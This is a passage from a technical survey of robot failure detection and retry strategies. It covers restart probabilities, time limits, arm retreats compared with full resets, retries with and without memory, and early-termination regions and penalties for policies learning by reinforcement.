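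If the difficulty comes from where the cup stands, the reset can also move it. When every reset draws a new position from the same mix of easy and hard ones, each attempt again has a 60% chance of success, and the chance of succeeding within three attempts is 93.6%. Moving the cup won't help if the problem is its shape or the lighting. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, plan to give their robot a separate skill for repositioning an object before a retry. Retries on their arm already looked independent, with 62% success just after a failure and 60% overall, although the 62% comes from only 13 retries.

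### A detector that makes mistakes

So far, we have assumed that every failure leads to a restart and no success is interrupted. Now suppose the detector catches a share $d$ of failing attempts and stops a share $f$ of attempts that would have succeeded. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways. The example uses $p = 0.6$, $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$.

| How the attempt ends | Probability | Example |
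|---|---|---|
| Success with no alarm | $p(1-f)$ | 54% |
| Alarm and restart | $r = pf + (1-p)d$ | 42% |
| Failure with no alarm | $(1-p)(1-d)$ | 4% |

To succeed on attempt $k$, the robot must have $k-1$ alarms in a row and then a success with no alarm, which has probability $r^{k-1}p(1-f)$. Adding this up over all $K$ attempts gives

$$P(\text{success}) = p(1-f)\,\frac{1-r^K}{1-r}$$

This comes to 54.0% for one attempt, 76.7% for two and 86.2% for three.

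With only one attempt allowed, the detector lowers the success rate from 60% to 54%, because stopping without restarting can prevent successes but not add any. The success rate also fell in the CycleVLA experiment described earlier when every alarm ended the attempt. That drop implies that the alarms stopped about 11% of the attempts that would have succeeded.

However many restarts the robot gets, its success rate can't exceed

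$$\frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f)+(1-p)(1-d)} = \frac{0.54}{0.58} \approx 93.1\%$$

The robot restarts only after an alarm, so a failure without an alarm ends the task. With unlimited restarts, every task eventually ends in an attempt without an alarm, and 93.1% of those attempts succeed. Iyengar proves the same formula for language models that generate many answers and submit one that a checker has accepted.

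A check of the finished scene can raise the ceiling on the success rate. If the check catches every missed failure and triggers a restart, the robot succeeds within three attempts 90.3% of the time, and the ceiling disappears. The robot's own judgment may not be good enough for this check. In *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose AI models controlling simulated arms wrongly reported success on 24% to 39% of the subtasks they attempted.

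False alarms affect the ceiling less than they affect how quickly the success rate approaches it. The following results compare two of FIPER's thresholds, the more sensitive one ($d = 0.91$, $f = 0.35$) and the conformal band ($d = 0.72$, $f = 0.16$), assuming $p = 0.6$ and independent attempts.

| Threshold | One attempt | Two | Three | Four | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive | 39% | 61% | 74% | 82% | 92% |
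| Conformal band | 50% | 70% | 77% | 80% | 82% |

With the sensitive threshold, a robot needs two attempts to match the success rate of a robot with no detector, and four to exceed that of a robot using the conformal band. Engineers therefore have to choose the threshold and the restart limit together. The more restarts a robot has, the more false alarms it can tolerate in exchange for fewer missed failures.

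If the detector is there to prevent damage, it should stay on during the last attempt, even though a false alarm can no longer lead to a restart. In the main example, switching it off for that attempt raises the success rate with three attempts from 86.2% to 87.3%, but it also raises the share of tasks in which the robot carries on with a failing third attempt from 0.7% to 7.1%.

Unequal difficulty and missed failures also make each other's effects worse. If the success rate per attempt is 95% in half the scenes and 25% in the other half, the same detector gives 74.2% after three attempts instead of 86.2%. Of the attempts that end without an alarm, 7% of first attempts are failures, compared with 22% of third attempts, because mostly hard scenes remain by then. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds this pattern in code written by language models. Once wrongly accepted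 programs are penalized, more attempts soon bring smaller gains and then losses.

### More attempts mean more chances of harm

A reset can put an upright cup back on the counter, but it can't mend a broken one, and each new attempt could break the cup.

The first attempt always happens, the second happens only after an alarm, and the third only after two. The expected number of attempts is therefore

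$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{K-1} = \frac{1-r^K}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.42$ and three attempts allowed, this is about 1.6. If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm, 1,000 tasks lead to about 16 harmful events instead of 10. (The true figure is slightly lower, because a broken cup usually ends the task.)

The same factor appears in the formula for success, so success and harm grow in proportion. One attempt per task gives 540 successes and 10 harmful events per 1,000 tasks, and three attempts give 862 successes and 16 harmful events. Both cases have 54 successes per harmful event, so in this model restarts increase the number of completed tasks without reducing the harm per completed task.

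When scenes differ in difficulty, later attempts yield fewer successes per harmful event. In the 95% and 25% example, about 255 of 1,000 tasks reach a third attempt, which produces 64 successes and 2.5 harmful events, or about 25 successes per harmful event. The ratio is probably even lower in practice, because failed attempts tend to be more dangerous than successful ones and hard scenes produce more failures.

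The whole loop is safer than a single attempt with no detector only if the early stops prevent enough harm. Allowing three attempts results in 1.6 attempts on average, so the detector has to cut the harm per attempt by more than 37%. That is realistic only if most of the damage comes after the failure rather than at the moment it happens.

### When to give up on an attempt

A robot with limited time also has to decide how long each attempt may last. A short limit wastes less time on failures but cuts off attempts that would have succeeded slowly. In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman analyzed this tradeoff for computer programs that make random choices, which may finish in a second on one run and take hours on the next.

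Let $T$ be the time a run needs to succeed, counted as infinite if it never does. With a fixed limit of $t$, each run lasts $\min(T, t)$, and on average it takes $1/P(T \le t)$ runs to get a success. The expected total time, as Scaman (2023), in *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities*, restates their result, is

$$\frac{E[\min(T,t)]}{P(T \le t)}$$

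The best strategy is to use whichever $t$ minimizes this and keep it for every run. If runs are independent and their odds are known, a failure provides no new information, so the best limit for the second run is the same as for the first (Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025, *Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts*).

If a program finishes after one second with probability 1/100 and otherwise runs forever, restarting it every second gives an answer after 100 seconds on average. In experiments with software that plans a robot's path, where a restart moves nothing in the real world, restarts often made planning several times faster. They didn't help on a task where the planning time hardly varied.

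According to *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017), restarting helps if the median run time is less than half the mean. Stopping every run at the median gives each one a 50% chance of finishing, so success takes two runs on average, and the expected total time is at most twice the median. A failed robot attempt may never finish, which makes the mean infinite, so some time limit always helps if restarting takes no time. But a badly chosen limit can be worse than none. For example, if the cup task takes at least 20 seconds, a 15-second limit guarantees failure.

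### Where robots break the theory

*Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (2025) states outright that its model treats starting a new run as "free". For a robot, it isn't. With a one-minute reset, the program that needed 100 seconds would need about 100 minutes, nearly all of it spent on resets. If each reset takes $c$ seconds, the expected time becomes

$$\frac{E[\min(T,t)] + c\,P(T>t)}{P(T \le t)}$$

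Suppose that in the cup task, 45% of attempts succeed at 20 seconds, 10% at 30 seconds and 5% at 60 seconds, and the other 40% never succeed. The table gives the expected time to a success.

| Time limit per attempt | Free restart | One-minute reset | 30-minute wait for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | **44 s** | 118 s | 37 min |
| 30 s | 46 s | **95 s** | 25 min |
| 60 s | 65 s | 105 s | **21 min** |

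The longer a reset takes, the longer the robot should continue an attempt before giving up. These averages assume unlimited restarts, but a fixed time budget leads to a similar choice. *PASS@(k,T)*, a measure from *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds when each may take at most $T$ steps. With four minutes in total and one-minute resets, the cup robot has time for three attempts of 20 seconds, three of 30 or two of 60. The chances that at least one attempt succeeds are 83%, 91% and 84%, respectively.

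A fixed time limit is also a crude way to decide when to restart. *Dynamic Restart Policies*, by Kautz, Horvitz and colleagues, has a program use what it observes during a run to make that decision, much as a failure detector does. *First Passage Time in Geometric Resetting of First-Order Methods in Linear Programming* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for an optimization program, which should restart when its expected remaining time exceeds the expected time from a fresh start. A robot has to count the reset time as part of the fresh start. By this rule, it should abandon a jammed cup at once but let a slow, steady approach continue past the usual time.

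The odds that an attempt will succeed within a given time are rarely known in advance. Luby and colleagues devised a sequence of time limits for this case, which begins 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, in any unit that suits the task. Its expected total time exceeds the best possible by at most a logarithmic factor, but the proven bound includes a multiplier of 192. The guarantee is of little use for a robot allowed two restarts, which would reach only the first three limits. A few dozen recorded attempts are probably a better guide to setting its limit.

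Runs aren't independent when scenes differ in difficulty, so a failure is evidence that the scene is hard. *Restart Policies with Dependence among Runs* (Ruan, Horvitz and Kautz, 2002) drops the independence assumption and computes the best limit for each run in turn. The cup robot could do the same using its estimate of the scene's difficulty. After one failure in the 95% and 25% example, it should weigh calling a person against a retry with a 29% chance of success, not 60%.

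The theory also leaves out harm, because a program that runs too long wastes only time. On average, the cup robot needs about 2.2 attempts per success with the 20-second limit and 1.7 with the 60-second limit. So if the main danger is in each grasp or reset, the shorter limit causes more harm, even though it is the fastest choice when restarts take no time. If the danger instead comes from an arm that keeps pushing, the shorter limit is both faster and safer.

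## What have experiments with repeated attempts measured?

If attempts were independent, one restart would raise a 60% success rate to 84%. Most measured gains are smaller. The size of the gain depends on whether the robot restores the whole scene, only its arm or nothing between attempts, and on whether it keeps a record of what went wrong.

### Retreating the arm and trying again

Landeg and Tambe measured how well retreating the arm works when the objects are not reset. Their system, Backtrack, adds a small failure detector to a VLA whose weights stay fixed. Like *SAFE*'s detector, it uses the VLA's internal features and is trained on attempts labeled only as successes or failures. Landeg and Tambe used about 8,000 to 20,000 attempts for each VLA.

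After an alarm, the controller reverses the movements the arm made, which can differ from those the policy commanded. If the arm has been pushing against a drawer without moving, reversing the commands would pull it back a distance it never advanced. The arm retreats either for a fixed number of steps or until the predicted chance of failure drops below a second threshold.

The main test used LIBERO's ten long tasks, with 2,500 attempts per VLA in each condition. Both conditions had twice the usual time limit, and time spent retreating counted toward that limit.

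| VLA | Success without retreat | Success with retreat | Gain in points | Net share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 7.4 | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 1.6 | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 7.1 | 48% |

These gains are in addition to the 2.3 to 3.7 points from the longer time limit alone. Landeg and Tambe chose the controller's settings using three of their five sets of runs. On the other two sets, the gains were 7.2, 0.7 and 7.4 points. The result for π0.5 is therefore the least certain of the three.

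Shorter tasks left less room for improvement because the VLAs already succeeded in 85% to 99% of attempts. Eight of the nine measured effects were between −0.4 and +1.3 points. The ninth was a gain of 5.1 points for SmolVLA on one set of tasks.

Only 29 of 30,000 attempts with Backtrack failed without an alarm, but many alarms were unnecessary. On the long tasks, π0-FAST failed in 14.7% of attempts when run without retreat, while the controller retreated at least once in 33.7% of attempts. So in at least 19% of attempts, it probably interrupted a run that would have succeeded. The success rate still rose because an unnecessary retreat only delays the task, instead of ending it as an unnecessary termination would.

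That time can add up. With a lower alarm threshold and retreats of up to 150 steps, π0.5 did 1.9 points worse than with no retreat. At the same threshold, a fixed retreat of 50 steps gained 0.8 points.

### Why more retreats added little

Landeg and Tambe also varied the largest number of retreats per attempt, running π0.5 1,500 times with each limit.

| Retreats allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
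|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 94.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.2% | 95.7% |

Allowing one retreat removed about 32% of the failures. The success rates for one to five retreats all lie within 0.6 percentage points of each other. If each further retreat had also removed 32% of the remaining failures, five retreats would have brought the success rate to about 99%. The test was too small to show that extra retreats are useless. The data are compatible with anything from a 2.8-point advantage for three retreats to a 2.2-point advantage for one.

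Many of the failures that remain after one retreat probably involve something that moving the arm cannot fix, such as a toppled cup or a strategy that the policy repeats. Lack of time probably doesn't explain them. On the long tasks, more than 800 of the 1,040 steps typically remained after the first alarm, and five retreats of 50 steps take only 250.

This limit also differs from a restart limit in a safety loop. After the last permitted retreat, the controller ignores further alarms and the policy runs until it succeeds or runs out of time. To prevent damage, the controller would have to stop the arm instead.

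Moving the arm back also reduces the benefit of retrying. On MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, Landeg and Tambe compared a normal retreat with an instant return to the arm's earlier state, which is possible only in a simulator. SmolVLA succeeded in 70.6% of attempts without help. The normal retreat added 2.8 percentage points and the instant return added 5.7.

The instant return is more exact and takes no time, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages. In other runs with twice the time limit, the normal retreat gained 4.0 points with the same settings, which suggests that lost time explains part of the gap. Either way, an experiment that restores a robot's state by editing the simulator will probably overstate what a physical retreat can do.

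### Rescues that would have happened anyway

When an attempt succeeds after a retreat, the retreat may not be the cause. Many policies choose their actions partly at random, so a second run from the same scene can succeed even if the first one failed.

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, measured how often this happens. They tested π0.5 on four tasks from RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. In each of 324 scenes per task, they ran the policy three times alone and three times with an intervention, which gave 972 pairs of attempts per task and 3,888 in all. As a control, they also compared pairs of runs from the same scene in which the policy had no help.

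The simulator was deterministic, so only the policy's random choices could change the result. In 39% to 60% of scenes, depending on the task, three unassisted runs did not all end the same way.

The intervention started when the arm had almost stopped moving and most successful attempts would already have finished. A small network, which Sheng and colleagues call a corrector, then moved the arm for 40 steps and handed control back to the policy. Its only input was the arms' joint angles. It had learned from recoveries that a planning program computed from the exact positions of the objects in the simulator.

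Two rates describe the effect. The rescue rate is the share of failing attempts that become successes, and the breakage rate is the share of successful attempts that become failures. A plain re-run also produces both kinds of change, because outcomes vary by luck.

| Task | Success alone | Rescue rate: corrector | Rescue rate: re-run | Breakage rate: corrector | Breakage rate: re-run | Net gain in points (95% interval) |
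|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 54.0% | 63.5% | 43.2% | 29.1% | 36.8% | 13.5 (9.4 to 17.7) |
| Rotate a QR code | 60.8% | 40.7% | 43.3% | 25.2% | 27.9% | 0.6 (−2.9 to 4.2) |
| Place an object to the left of another | 38.3% | 22.5% | 20.8% | 30.4% | 33.6% | 2.3 (−1.0 to 5.6) |
| Place an object to the right of another | 34.0% | 21.5% | 21.5% | 44.2% | 41.8% | −0.8 (−4.3 to 2.5) |

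On the hammer task, 63.5% of failures became successes with the corrector and 43.2% did with a plain re-run, so only about 20 percentage points are due to the corrector. On the QR code task, the figure with the corrector was 40.7%, slightly lower than with a plain re-run. The corrector had no detectable effect on that task or on either placement task.

The control changes what one can claim about rescues, but not the net gain. On average, re-running attempts rescues as many as it breaks, so its net effect is zero. Landeg and Tambe compare overall success rates with and without the retreat, so their gains need no such correction.

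### The break-even rule

The two rates and the policy's ordinary success rate determine whether an intervention helps. Let $b$ be the success rate without the intervention, $\rho$ the rescue rate and $\beta$ the breakage rate. Of the attempts that would have succeeded, a share $1-\beta$ still do. Of those that would have failed, a share $\rho$ now succeed. The new success rate is therefore $b(1-\beta) + (1-b)\rho$, and subtracting $b$ gives the net gain:

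$$\text{net gain} = \rho(1-b) - \beta b$$

This is positive when

$$\frac{\rho}{\beta} > \frac{b}{1-b}$$

For the hammer task, $0.635 \times 0.46 - 0.291 \times 0.54$ is about 0.135, which matches the measured gain of 13.5 points.

This condition becomes harder to meet as the policy improves. If the cup robot succeeds 60% of the time, the rescue rate has to be more than 1.5 times the breakage rate, and at a success rate of 95%, more than 19 times. Landeg and Tambe derive the same rule and give an extreme example. On one set of short tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 99.2% of attempts, or 124 successes for every failure. An intervention that broke 1% of those successes would lower the success rate even if it rescued every failure.

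The rule also shows when to ignore an alarm. Some alarms occur on attempts that would have recovered unaided, and a second classifier might recognize and suppress them. Suppose a share $q$ of the suppressed alarms are of this kind. Suppressing them saves about $\beta q$ successes per alarm and gives up about $\rho(1-q)$ rescues, so it pays only if

$$q > \frac{\rho}{\rho+\beta}$$

On the hammer task, that threshold is 68.6%. Sheng and colleagues' best classifier reached 63.3%, so acting on every alarm was better.

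They recommend estimating $b$, $\rho$ and $\beta$ from a few hundred pairs of attempts before deploying any correction. With 324 pairs, the check correctly identified the hammer task, where the ratio of rescues to breakage was 1.84 and the threshold was 1.08. The QR code task's ratio was 1.31 with 324 pairs, well below its threshold of 1.72, but slightly above its threshold with all 972 pairs. A check of this size can detect a large benefit, but it can't determine whether correction helps when the ratio is close to the threshold.

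### A scripted retreat did as well as the learned corrector

To find out which part of the system produced the gain on the hammer task, Sheng and colleagues replaced the corrector with simpler responses. One was a scripted retreat, in which the arms move in a straight line through joint space to where they were 120 steps earlier. In one version, they also replaced the motion monitor with a timer that triggered the retreat at step 148 in any attempt still running.

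| Response on the hammer task | Net change in success rate |
|---|---|
| Pausing the arm | Less than 2 points |
| The same fixed action in every scene | Less than 2 points |
| Learned corrector, started by the monitor | +13.5 points |
| Scripted retreat, started by the monitor | +14.9 points |
| Scripted retreat, started by the timer | +15.3 points |
| Planner with exact object positions, at every alarm | About −15 points |

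A timer and a scripted movement therefore did about as well as the full system. Sheng and colleagues do not call them equivalent, because some intervals for the difference extend beyond the five-point margin they set in advance. Pausing had almost no effect, so the gain must come from where the arm ends up. This fits the result from *Rewind-IL*, described earlier, in which the return point mattered more than the detector.

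The timer's success shows that a late, crude trigger can be good enough for finishing the task, since an attempt that has run for that long is probably stuck. But it is only weak evidence that a timer prevents damage, because an arm that jams at step 20 would keep pushing for another 128 steps.

The scripted retreat gave no detectable benefit on the other three tasks. On the task of placing an object to the left of another, it turned successes into failures 12.6 percentage points more often than a plain re-run did, with an interval of 0.8 to 24.2. A badly timed retreat wastes one attempt in a simulator but could cause a collision on a real robot, so Sheng and colleagues suggest using the break-even check to decide whether to allow the retreat.

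### What a full scene reset might add

The re-runs also make it possible to estimate the value of a full reset. A re-run starts from the original scene, just as a restart after a perfect reset would. If the robot restarts only after a failure, it never breaks a success, so $\beta$ is zero and the net gain is the re-run's rescue rate times the share of attempts that fail. For the hammer task, this is

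$$0.432 \times 0.46 \approx 0.199$$

or 19.9 points. Sheng and colleagues calculated this figure but did not test it, because their system could neither recognize a failed attempt at its end nor put the objects back. They advise anyone whose robot can do both to compare other methods with a full reset first.

The same calculation gives 17 points for the QR code task and 13 and 14 for the two placement tasks. Neither the corrector nor the scripted retreat had a detectable effect on these tasks. A full reset may therefore help in many more situations than an arm retreat, as one would expect if the objects are often the problem.

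These estimates are optimistic for a real robot because they assume that the detector never errs and that every reset works. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the best automatic method restored the scene 76% of the time. At that rate, if the robot failed after every unsuccessful reset, the gain on the hammer task would fall to about 15 points. That is no better than the gain from the scripted retreat, which takes 40 steps instead of a reset and a whole new attempt. The calculation also assumes that each failing attempt runs to its end, so it doesn't account for the protection that stopping early would give.

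The re-runs also test the independence formula. If every scene were equally hard, a re-run after a failure would succeed as often as any other attempt. On the hammer task, that would be 54% of the time, but re-runs succeeded 43.2% of the time. On the other tasks, the success rate fell from 60.8% to 43.3%, from 38.3% to 20.8% and from 34.0% to 21.5%. Some scenes are clearly harder than others, and failures are more common in them, as in the earlier example with half easy and half hard scenes.

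### Restarting with and without a memory

LEAF, the benchmark of slips and traps described earlier, resets the scene on 34 of its 40 simulated tasks. It mainly tests general-purpose models that control the arm through software tools and were not trained on demonstrations of the tasks. These models are useful for comparison because an experimenter can choose what they remember from one attempt to the next.

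Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, failed its first attempt in 57 of the 102 scenes that allow a reset. Xie and colleagues then gave it up to two more attempts at each of these scenes. They reset the scene to the same layout each time and varied only the model's record of earlier attempts.

| Record of earlier attempts | Solved by the second attempt | Solved by the third attempt |
|---|---|---|
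| None | 11 of 57 | 14 of 57 |
| Camera images and outcomes | 13 of 57 | 22 of 57 |
| Images, robot readings and outcomes | 20 of 57 | 29 of 57 |
| Full history, including the model's own reasoning and commands | 24 of 57 | 36 of 57 |

Without a record of earlier attempts, the second attempt solved 19% of the scenes and the third solved 3 of the remaining 46 (7%). With the full history, the second attempt solved 42% and the third solved 12 of the remaining 33 (36%). Retrying without a record soon left few failures that luck could fix, while the record helped later attempts keep solving scenes.

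Across all 102 scenes, three attempts led to success in 58% of scenes without a record of earlier attempts and 79% with the full history. If attempts were independent, the first-attempt success rate of 44% would give 83%. The shortfall without a record is large because every scene contains a trap that defeats the obvious strategy. Slips are probably more common and traps rarer in ordinary kitchens, so retries without a record should succeed more often there than in LEAF.

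A policy trained by imitation usually restarts with the same weights and no memory of the last attempt, which puts it in the first row of the table. Xie and colleagues trained four such policies on 511 recordings of successful attempts and tested them on 31 new scenes, again with up to three attempts. π0.5 solved 2 scenes on the first attempt and 7 within three. The combined total for all four policies rose from 12 to 21 out of 124. One of the four stores earlier camera images during an attempt, but it clears them at every reset.

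Even a full history helps only if the model changes the choice that caused the failure. In one LEAF task, a transparent lid covers a box that the model has to fill. Four models made 36 attempts, and none removed the lid. In another task, an empty carton collapses under a stack of objects, and 15 of the 17 attempts that followed a collapse ended in another one. The models mostly adjusted their speed or aim instead.

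Information about the cause of a failure helped much more than another try. On eight of the harder tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 43% of retries when it had the record of the failed attempt but no explanation of why it failed. When Xie and colleagues added a sentence about the hidden cause, it succeeded in 93%.

A short set of general instructions also helped. It tells a model to test its assumptions with small, reversible movements and, after a failure, to change at least one important choice, such as which object to grasp or which way to push. With GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model, these instructions raised success on the first attempt from 47.5% to 52.5% and success within three attempts from 75% to 90%.

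### Which failures a second try fixes

RoboARCade measures repeated attempts without resets. It gives general-purpose models long simulated tasks, such as starting a laboratory machine or assembling a stool. The models can retry each step until their time runs out, but objects they knock over stay where they fell. GPT-6 Astra completed 34% of all steps on the first try, 43% within two tries and 50% with five or more. These rates include steps it never reached, so they understate its success on the steps it tried.

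Sharma and colleagues sorted the failed attempts by cause and recorded how often the next attempt succeeded. The table gives the results for three models that used the same visual interface.

| Cause of the failed try | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right approach, imprecise movement | 33% | 37% | 9% |
| Wrong approach | 22% | 26% | 2% |
| Wrong object | 0% | 0% | 0% |

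The imprecise movements resemble slips and the wrong approaches resemble traps, and as expected, retrying works better after a slip. The difference is only 11 percentage points for the two stronger models, which can detect that an approach has failed and sometimes come up with another. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the same kind of error in 76% of its retries after a wrong approach. The bottom row is based on only 5 to 14 retries per model, so its zeros show little more than that such recoveries are uncommon.

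Policies trained by imitation usually don't check whether an action worked, so they are probably closer to the weakest model here than to the strongest, at least after a wrong approach. A monitor that could tell an imprecise grasp from a wrong approach could restart the robot in the first case and call a person in the second.

### How to report repeated attempts

Robots with the same final success rate can need different numbers of attempts. Suppose two robots that handle cups get up to two attempts at each task. One succeeds on 80% of its first attempts and 25% of its second attempts, while the other succeeds on 40% and 75%. Both complete 85% of their tasks, but over 1,000 tasks the first robot must be reset for a second attempt 200 times and the other 600 times.

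*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), a study of language models that write control programs for a simulated arm, separately reports success on the first run, the share of first-run failures that a method solves within a given number of retries, and success within all six runs. It also tests every retry method on the same 252 stored failures, so no method benefits from an easier set.

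The right control depends on what the experiment is meant to show. Researchers need plain re-runs from the same starting scenes to show that an intervention rescues failing attempts. They need retries without memory, as in LEAF, to show that a robot learns from its failures. A test of arm retreat should also give the unassisted policy the same total time, as Landeg and Tambe did.

Testers should also run both versions in the same period. Sheng and colleagues repeated one set of 324 hammer attempts eleven times with identical code, and the unassisted success rate varied by as much as 14.5 points. They could not identify the cause, and chance alone would explain a range of only about nine points. The variation was larger than the 13.5-point gain they were measuring, so comparing a new version with an earlier success rate could hide the entire gain or show one that doesn't exist. Testers can't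 repeat a scene exactly on a real robot, but they can rebuild the same intended arrangement for each version, for example with the photograph overlay that RoboChallenge uses.

Results from small tests should include counts and ranges as well as percentages. *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trains policies on demonstrations of recovery, reports 64 successes in 80 attempts (80%), with a 95% interval from 70% to 87%. Repeated attempts at one scene provide less information than the same number at different scenes, because a hard scene tends to produce failures every time. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat all the runs from one scene as a single unit when they compute their intervals.

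Ge and colleagues also report success separately for normal starts and for failure states, in which something has already gone wrong. A policy they trained only on ordinary successful demonstrations completed 30 of 80 attempts from normal starts and none of 80 from failure states.

Their test lets the policy reinsert a brush or restack a fallen cube as often as it can in five minutes, but the attempt counts as a failure if the policy returns the robot to its initial pose or sets the task up again. A stop-and-reset loop would therefore score no recoveries, even if it eventually completed every task. This rule makes sense for testing whether a policy can repair its own errors. Researchers testing the loop should instead allow restarts, count them and report who or what restored the scene.

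Measuring human and robot time can reveal differences between methods that success rates don't show. Telrandhe and Sharma compared two rules for running practice on a real arm. The arm succeeded in 79% of 47 attempts under the first rule and 66% of 32 under the second, which is too few attempts to tell the rules apart with confidence. But the second rule used more than four times as much human time and 15% more robot time per success.

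The simulated experiments above measured whether robots finished their tasks, so they can't show whether stopping and retrying made anything safer. To measure safety, testers would have to count collisions, drops and broken objects with and without stopping and retrying. They should report these counts per task, not per attempt, because restarts add attempts.

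## What does ending attempts early do to a policy that is still learning?

Most of the experiments so far used policies that had finished training, so a stop affected only the attempt in progress. Other robots keep practicing through reinforcement learning after learning from demonstrations. Each stop then also affects what their policies learn, as with the hard limits in ENPIRE.

### Why practice attempts end early

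A policy that is still learning makes more errors than a finished one and deliberately tries unusual actions to find better ones. Ending failed attempts early limits the damage, as it does for a finished policy, and also saves time. Once the cup has rolled under the counter, the policy learns little about putting cups in drawers from the rest of the attempt.

Ending attempts early saves time, which matters even in a simulator, where no hardware can break. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) trains simulated animals to imitate recorded movements, and it ends an attempt when the body strays too far from the recording. This keeps the training data free of states from which the animal can't recover.

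In *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023) trained a real robot arm to lift a foam block, open a drawer and hang a cloth on a hook. They first trained a cloned policy on 10 to 30 demonstrations per task. During practice, the cloned policy and a new policy each proposed an action, and the robot executed the action with the higher estimated value.

To protect the equipment, the team measured the range of hand positions and rotations in the demonstrations and widened it by a fixed amount. If the hand leaves this range, the attempt ends with zero reward. For the cloth task, they also had to block the area directly under the hook, because the arm hit it there. A separate range for each coordinate forms a box, which can include places where no demonstrator went. In the cup task, the box could easily include the drawer's front edge.

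After practice, the robot hung the cloth in 85% of 20 tests, compared with 65% for the cloned policy. A robot can therefore learn a good deal within such limits. The experiment had no version without the limits, so it can't show how much they helped.

### Building a stop region from demonstrations

In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) build a more precise region from the individual states that demonstrators visit. Their method doesn't need the demonstrators' actions, so videos could be enough.

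1. Record a number of demonstrations.
2. For each state, calculate the share of demonstrations that visit it at least once.
3. Remove the least-visited states, as long as the shares of all removed states add up to no more than an allowance $\xi$.
4. During practice, end the attempt with no further reward as soon as the robot enters a removed state.

Suppose an attempt lasts $H$ steps and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let $h(s)$ be the probability that the demonstrator visits state $s$ during an attempt, and let $J$ be the expected total reward. If $\pi_e$ is the demonstrator and $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the stops, then

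$$J(\pi_e) - J(\hat\pi) \le H \sum_{s\ \text{removed}} h(s)$$

This is because the demonstrator, working under the same stops, would lose reward only in attempts that enter a removed state. The probability of such an attempt is at most the sum of the $h(s)$, and the loss in each one is at most $H$. The best policy under the stops does at least as well as the demonstrator would.

With $H = 100$ and an allowance of 0.02, the loss is at most 2 of 100 possible reward units, and it is zero if the demonstrator never visits a removed state. However, the bound doesn't guarantee that the robot will find the best policy. It also measures loss relative to the demonstrator, and a better method than any demonstrator used may pass through the removed states.

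The bound can be very loose. If 1% of demonstrations take a detour through the same 50 rare states, removing those states adds 0.5 to the sum. The bound then allows a loss of 50 units, although the demonstrator would lose at most 1.

In practice, the visit probabilities are estimates. For $n$ demonstrations and $|S|$ possible states, Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the loss is at most $(\xi + \epsilon)H$ with probability at least

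$$1 - |S|\,e^{-2\epsilon^2 n/|S|^2}$$

The guarantee is far more pessimistic than the experimental results. Even with only 16 states, it requires about 1.8 million demonstrations to achieve $\epsilon = 0.02$ with 95% confidence, but in one of the experiments 10 were enough to build a very good region.

That experiment used FrozenLake, a game in which a character crosses slippery ice to reach a goal and moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time. The team ended an attempt whenever it reached one of the least-visited half of the states. Two standard learning methods then improved much faster and ended with only slightly lower scores. Removing too many states cut off the route to the goal. Regions based on deliberately flawed demonstrators still worked well.

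The team also trained policies to balance a pendulum and to make a simulated two-dimensional cheetah run. For these continuous movements, they used simple minimum and maximum limits. Without stops, the pendulum policy began by spinning the pendulum as fast as it could, and many cheetah policies flipped onto their backs and scooted along. The limits ruled out these behaviors, and the policies learned faster and more reliably. But the team took the limits from policies it had already trained without stops, so the comparison doesn't count the training needed to produce a demonstrator.

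All these tests were simulated, and applying the method to a real robot would be harder. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so the program can't rely on counting visits to each one. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest measuring how unusual a state is instead, as some failure detectors for finished policies do.

A robot can also avoid early termination by never moving, because every demonstration includes the starting position, so that position is inside the region. The paper proposes using a different region for each time step, or ending the attempt when the robot visits a state more often than the demonstrator did.

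### What penalty a stop needs

Ending an attempt with no further reward doesn't always discourage unsafe behavior. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, work out what penalty is needed. They start with a safety-constrained problem, in which the policy must maximize reward while keeping its total cost (for example, one unit per collision) at or below a limit $C$.

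A task with a limit $C$ on total cost can be turned into an early-terminated decision process. The task is the same until the total cost exceeds $C$. The attempt then ends, and the policy receives a final reward $r_e$, which is usually negative. For deterministic tasks, the original and early-terminated problems provably have the same best policy if $r_e$ is low enough.

A policy that stays within the limit never triggers the stop, so it earns the same reward in both problems. A policy that breaks the limit keeps what it earned before the stop and then receives $r_e$. If the best safe policy for the cup earns 3 units and an unsafe one earns 5 before breaking the limit, $r_e$ must be below −2 for the safe policy to score higher. With a final reward of zero, as in Ainsworth's method, the unsafe policy would score higher.

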